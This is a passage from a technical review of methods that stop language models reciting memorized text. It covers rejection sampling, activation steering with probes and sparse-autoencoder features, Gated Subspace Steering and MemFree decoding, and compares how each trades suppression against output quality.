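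If the detector rejects a share q of the drafts and attempts are unlimited, the system needs 1/(1 − q) drafts on average. The chance that the detector rejects K drafts in a row is q^K. In the last three rows of this table, the detector makes no mistakes.

| Situation | Drafts rejected | Average number of drafts | Chance of ten failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, false-alarm rate of 5% | 5% | 1.05 | almost 0 |
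| Prompt that leads to a copy four times in ten | 40% | 1.7 | 0.01% |
| Fifty memorized tokens, each with probability 0.99 | 61% | 2.5 | 0.7% |
| Fifty memorized tokens, each with probability 0.999 | 95% | 20.5 | 61% |

False alarms do less harm when the system responds by writing a new draft than when it stops, because the user still gets an answer and the model generates only about 5% more text. This assumes that false alarms occur at random. If something in the prompt causes them, such as a famous poem that the user has quoted, every draft may trigger one.

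The last row is for a passage that the model knows very well. If each draft has 400 tokens, the system discards 7,800 tokens on average, and at 50 tokens a second the user waits almost three minutes. With a detector running during generation, the system can abandon a draft at the first alarm. If the recitation starts at the first token and the alarm comes 20 tokens later, the discarded text falls to 390 tokens, which adds about eight seconds. When a recitation starts late in a response, the system could rewind instead of starting over. It would have to return to a point before the recitation began, because otherwise the start of the passage stays in the context and the model will probably continue it again.

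Making sampling more random does little to reduce recitation. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024) tested nucleus sampling, a common method that draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Even large sets barely reduced memorized output, because the memorized token often has most of the probability. Rejecting a memorized output and generating again fails with greedy decoding, which produces the same text each time. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* calls this approach "retroactive censoring" and points out that a model confident enough in a memorized string may never produce an acceptable output.

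Resampling also gives recitations more chances to pass the detector. Suppose the model recites in 95% of drafts and the detector misses one recitation in ten, independently each time. Of every 1,000 drafts, 95 recitations and 50 novel texts pass, so about two-thirds of the released responses are recitations. If the system stopped at each alarm instead of resampling, only 9.5% of requests would end in a released recitation.

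Rejection sampling can only raise the probability of text that the detector accepts. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) proves that the loss per token on other text rises by at most −(ln ε)/n, where n is the length of the text and ε is a minimum acceptance rate. For 500 tokens and ε = 0.01, that is 0.009 nats. This limit holds only if the system sometimes releases flagged text. A filter that never releases a flagged draft makes that text impossible to produce, and if the alarm was false, the user loses a legitimate answer.

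A system can avoid the wait by sampling several drafts at once and releasing the one with the lowest score, but it must generate all of them every time. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) studies a version that draws n responses from a model trained without the protected works. No selection rule can make a text more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. On a server running only that model, the draws use 21.8 times as many computing resources as a method that adjusts a single response token by token. The guarantee is of little use for a model that has memorized the passage, because the passage is already likely in a single draw and a limit of n times that probability doesn't rule out recitation.

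### Subtracting the probe's direction

Changing the activations avoids discarded drafts. Slonski did this with the weights of the trained memorization probe. If ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − α(ŵ·h)²ŵ

The projection ŵ·h measures how far the activation extends along the probe's direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. Slonski squared the projection so that the edit would change memorized tokens a lot and other tokens very little. With α = 0.05, a projection of 10 falls to 5, while a projection of 1 falls only to 0.95. Squaring also discards the sign, so a projection of −10 becomes −15. Any projection above 20 becomes negative because the edit subtracts more than the projection itself.

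The best α may differ between layers and between types of activation, so Slonski searched for good values with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful candidates. The goal was to raise the loss on memorized texts to that of novel texts while leaving the loss on novel texts unchanged. On the curated texts, the intervention achieved this almost exactly. In Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, the unmodified model predicted "nation" after "one day live in a" with near certainty. With the intervention, the model's top predictions were "house" (22%), "place" (11%) and "world" (6%).

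Repetition was harder to suppress. The same method raised the loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about three, but didn't remove the effect completely. It also raised the loss somewhat on other text, which Slonski attributes to the names and common phrases that recur in ordinary writing.

Slonski concludes that the probe found features with a causal effect on recall, but Rupa and Andy removed a probe's direction from one layer of a smaller Pythia model and hardly affected recall. Both results could hold if recall depends on several layers, since Slonski's search could set a separate strength for each layer. However, the search optimised the outcome directly, and Slonski reports no comparison with random directions of the same size. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in a way that happens to hurt memorized text most.

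### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than neurons. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open chat model from Google, by adding one feature's direction v to the activations:

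h′ = h + αβv

Here α is the largest activation observed for that feature, and β is the steering strength. In each of 100 runs, the researchers randomly chose layer 9, 20 or 31, one of that layer's 131,072 features, and a strength between −100 and 100. They did not look for features connected with memorization. They asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels and scored its answers with a measure much like ROUGE-L.

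Overlap with the real openings fell sharply at all three layers once the steering strength exceeded 50 in either direction, and no particular feature stood out. Suri and colleagues take this as support for their view that any change to the activations can disrupt recall. It also suggests that strong steering damages the output in general, and that a word-for-word quotation is easy to damage.

Their tests of language quality fit this interpretation. BERTScore and METEOR compare the model's paraphrases of news sentences with human ones, and higher scores are better. The researchers also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, for which lower scores are better.

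| | No steering | Layer 31 | Layer 20 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 59.4 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| METEOR | 33.6 | 21.9 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| Perplexity, relative to no steering | 1 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 2.17 |

These averages include runs with weak steering, which barely affected performance on the reasoning benchmarks, so steering strongly enough to suppress memorization probably lowers performance by more than the averages indicate. At strengths above 50, steering at layer 9 clearly hurt performance on tests of date calculation, logical deduction, sarcasm and general knowledge. Steering at layer 20 preserved performance on general knowledge but not on the other three, while steering at layer 31 kept performance close to the unsteered model's on all four. Suri and colleagues therefore recommend steering at later layers with strengths between 50 and 100.

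They also warn about features that change the style of the text. A feature for Shakespeare quotations produced mock-Elizabethan prose, and one for cats made the model write about the word "meow" when asked for the opening of Harry Potter. The steering was active at every token, with no detector to confine it to recitations.

Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, choose features more deliberately. They rank each feature i by

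Q(i) = P(feature i is more active on a copyrighted text than on a general one)

SCOPE ranks features by a score that is essentially each feature's AUROC as a detector of copyrighted text. During generation, it sets the top-ranked features to zero whenever their activation exceeds a threshold. With this intervention, a Gemma model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 67.3% to 66.7%. However, the ranking compares copyrighted text with general text, not memorized text with a matched control, so the chosen features may respond to fiction or news in general, including passages that the model has not memorized.

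### Gated Subspace Steering

Zhang, Shang and Li's method, Gated Subspace Steering, uses one direction to detect a likely recitation and another to correct it. It changes the hidden state only where the detector responds strongly. The method builds on their target-reference ratio, which they compute in advance on training sequences. Tokens that the target model predicts better than the reference model form the high-signal set, and the rest form the background.

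The correction to the hidden state h_t has the form

Δh_t = −β(u·h_t)v

where u is the probe direction, v is the steering direction and β is the strength. To find good directions, let g_t be the gradient of the average log-probability of the high-signal tokens with respect to h_t. It shows how a small change to the hidden state would affect that log-probability. To a first approximation, the correction changes the log-probability by

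Σ g_t·Δh_t = −β uᵀMv, with M = Σ h_t g_tᵀ

where both sums run over the high-signal tokens. A large value of uᵀMv means that the probe responds strongly at exactly the tokens where moving along v makes the memorized text less likely. Maximising this value alone would favour probes that respond strongly to all text. Zhang, Shang and Li therefore require the probe's mean squared response on the background to be about 1:

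uᵀCu = 1, with C = (average of h_t h_tᵀ over the background) + γI

The small constant γ keeps the calculation stable, and v has length 1. The best pair of directions then follows in three steps:

1. Factor C into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, and compute L⁻¹M. This step, called whitening, puts all directions on the same scale relative to their size in background text.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits L⁻¹M into pairs of directions p and q ordered by strength.
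3. Take the strongest pair and set u = (Lᵀ)⁻¹p and v = q. To use several corrections at once, take several of the strongest pairs.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. On background text, the first is typically about 10 in size and the second about 1, and they vary independently. Let the first row of M be (20, 0) and the second (10, 0), so both entries help to detect memorized tokens but only changes to the first affect the output. Without whitening, the best probe of length 1 is (0.89, 0.45), which relies mainly on the first entry, even though that entry is large on all text. With whitening, it is (0.02, 0.98), which relies almost entirely on the second. The steering direction is (1, 0) in both cases, so with whitening the method detects recitation mainly from the second entry but steers by changing the first.

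During generation, a gate applies the correction only where the probe's response exceeds a threshold ε:

h′_t = h_t − β(u·h_t)v if |u·h_t| > ε, and h′_t = h_t otherwise

The researchers usually set ε so that about 10% of tokens in a calibration text exceed it. A more cautious variant starts correcting only at the second consecutive token above the threshold. Neither variant runs the reference model or computes gradients during generation. The gate can change the hidden state just before the model picks the next memorized token, so it doesn't need the lead time required by a system that has to stop a passage before it begins.

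### How selective the gate is

The probe's AUROC of 0.78 to 0.93 in two small models is for whole sequences, but the gate has to work at each token. In Pythia-2.8B, the single-token gate fired at least once in 96.9% of memorized sequences, but also in 78.4% of ordinary ones. Waiting for two tokens reduced these figures to 89.4% and 49.7%. Such a detector would be useless for stopping responses, but more tolerable for triggering corrections, since a brief unnecessary correction may do little harm.

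The derivation above covers only some of the experiments. Zhang, Shang and Li used the whitened directions on TinyMem, a benchmark of very small models. Exact recitation fell to zero. The mathematics models lost almost no accuracy, but the language models' perplexity rose from about 58 to 63. Applying the correction at every token, without the gate, also eliminated recitation but raised perplexity by a further 2.4 to 4.1 points, so the gate preserves some quality.

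For the Pythia results and the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, they skipped the whitening. They took the directions from the difference between the high-signal and background matrices, and used another correction:

h′ = h − β · max(u·h − ε, 0) / max(u·v, 0.001) · v

If u·v is above 0.001 and β is 1, this brings the probe's response down to the threshold. With β = 10, a response of 1.5ε becomes −3.5ε, far past the threshold on the negative side. The proof that the directions are optimal does not apply to this version.

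### What the suppression costs

In Pythia-6.9B, the share of test sequences that were (n,k)-memorized fell from 89.31% to 6.96%, while perplexity on other text rose from 19.46 to 29.15, which means the typical probability of a correct token fell by a third. In Pythia-2.8B, memorization fell from 52.87% to 6.93% and perplexity rose from 21.75 to 28.26. Another method, which removes weights associated with memorization, left 14.65% of the sequences memorized in Pythia-6.9B but raised perplexity only to 23.34.

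The next table compares the two gates using the same directions, threshold and strength. Reproduction is the share of memorized texts whose opening tokens the model still generated exactly, or the share of personal records it revealed in full. Quality is perplexity in the first four rows (lower is better) and accuracy on school mathematics problems in the last three (higher is better).

| Model and memorized text | No gate: reproduction | No gate: quality | One token: reproduction | One token: quality | Two tokens: reproduction | Two tokens: quality |
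|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, the Pile | 0.665 | 22.35 | 0.142 | 24.90 | 0.175 | 24.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, healthcare | 0.913 | 1.09 | 0.027 | 20.9 | 0.600 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 0.933 | 1.10 | 0.054 | 22.5 | 0.564 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic abstracts | 0.919 | 1.46 | 0.094 | 3.01 | 0.477 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics answers | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.538 | 77.7% | 0.848 | 94.0% |
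| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records, 3 copies | 0.77 | 61.0% | 0.01 | 22.0% | 0.35 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records, 8 copies | 1.00 | 60.0% | 0.84 | 47.3% | 1.00 | 57.0% |

The two-token gate kept most of the suppression in Pythia with less damage to the model's performance, but it lost much of the suppression in the fine-tuned Qwen models. On healthcare text, the single-token gate cut reproduction from 0.913 to 0.027 but raised perplexity from 1.09 to 20.9, which would make the model far less useful on such text. The two-token gate raised perplexity only to 1.77 but left reproduction at 0.600.

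A milder single-token gate may be a better compromise than either. When Zhang, Shang and Li raised the threshold and reduced β from 10 to 1, reproduction on healthcare text was 0.233 with a perplexity of 2.02. Most of the damage in the table therefore seems to come from the strong setting rather than from acting on single tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, though, when the researchers raised the single-token gate's threshold until both gates fired equally often, the two-token gate reduced recitation slightly more, by 49.0 percentage points compared with 45.4.

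The perplexity figures for Qwen are hard to interpret. A perplexity of 1.09 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 92%, which is very high for medical text that a model has not memorized. If the control documents were also partly memorized, some of the rise to 20.9 would be the intended effect. The researchers also used these documents to build the directions, so they caution that the measurement is not fully independent.

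Even with a better gate, steering may fail to protect the most duplicated personal records, which a model is also most likely to recite. Each fictional record contained an email address, a phone number and an account number. With three copies of each record in the training data, strong steering almost eliminated full disclosure, but mathematics accuracy fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the model still revealed 84% of the records in full and every email address.

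### Blocking exact matches during decoding

A system that has the training data can block copies without reading activations. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) introduced MemFree decoding, which does this. Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues published the final version in 2023 as *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another, so the system discards one token instead of a whole draft.

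To save space, Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter that stored only ten-token sequences occurring at least ten times in the Pile. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for all ten-token sequences. Ten thousand checks took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core, and a 50-token output needed 42 checks on average. Without the filter, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters completed more than 12,000 of the 30,000 test passages exactly. With it, the model completed four, which were not in the filter because they occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

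MemFree can also block legitimate text. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard benchmarks and found that 89% of the summaries of US bills contained at least one blocked sequence, often the name of a law. MemFree blocked only 3% of all ten-token sequences in those summaries, so it would leave most of each summary unaffected. A copyright filter may not need to cover the whole training set. *CopyBench* (2024), a benchmark of copying from fiction, built its version of MemFree from a list of books because searching a large corpus takes too much computation.

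### Whether near-copies get through

A model can satisfy MemFree by changing about one token in ten. In one example, it misspelled "Wildlife" as "Wildife" and continued with the memorized passage. In others, it changed capitalization or spacing, or turned a singular into a plural. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity to the original with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of one to four words and is 1 for identical texts. With MemFree, the average score stayed around 0.6 for models of all sizes. A reader would recognise many of these outputs as copies.

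*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) looks for longer quotations in the finished response instead. It checks every 25-character sequence against a Bloom filter and merges overlapping matches, so k matches in a row become one quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters. This also helps find passages stitched together from shorter quotations, but the system can only check text after the model has generated it.

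Steering could have the same weakness as MemFree, since changing one token is enough to pass an exact-match test. Replacing "nation" with "house" in King's speech, for example, would leave a near-copy if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Slonski's study measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether steering leaves near-copies. If a model had a loss of zero on nine tokens out of ten and a loss of 10 on the tenth, the average of 1.0 might look like successful suppression even though the model could still predict nearly the whole passage.

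The overlap score used by Suri and colleagues partly accounts for near-copies, because it allows gaps and changed words. But it also falls when the output becomes incoherent. In one of their examples, the steered model no longer quoted the opening of Harry Potter, but it still introduced Mr. Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, as a "very proud man".

In one test on Pythia-2.8B, Zhang, Shang and Li counted an inexact output as an approximate copy if its similarity to the original exceeded 0.5.

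| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 46.1% | 8.9% |
| Approximate copies | 42.2% | 34.1% |
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Exact copies fell by four-fifths, but exact and approximate copies together fell only by about half, from 88% to 43%. In another test, weak steering cut the share of exact copies from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of outputs that were not exact copies but had a very similar meaning rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some exact copies had probably become paraphrases or near-copies. Stronger steering reduced both shares but posed a greater risk to output quality.

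SCOPE is the only one of these steering studies that includes a direct comparison with MemFree. Zhang, Hu and Wan scored continuations of news articles and books on similarity of meaning, shared word sequences and the number of edits needed to recover the original. The table gives each method's average win rate, the chance that its output overlapped less with the original than a randomly chosen method's output on the same example.

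| Model and text | No protection | MemFree | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, news | 12.9% | 64.5% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, books | 6.8% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, news | 16.3% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, books | 8.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% |

SCOPE had the higher average in all four cases, with the largest gains on books, though MemFree did slightly better on two of the individual measures for Llama. Win rates measure only which method left less overlap, so both methods could still have left recognisable copies. The win rates also include texts that the model might not have memorized. For those texts, any change in style would reduce the overlap without preventing a recitation.
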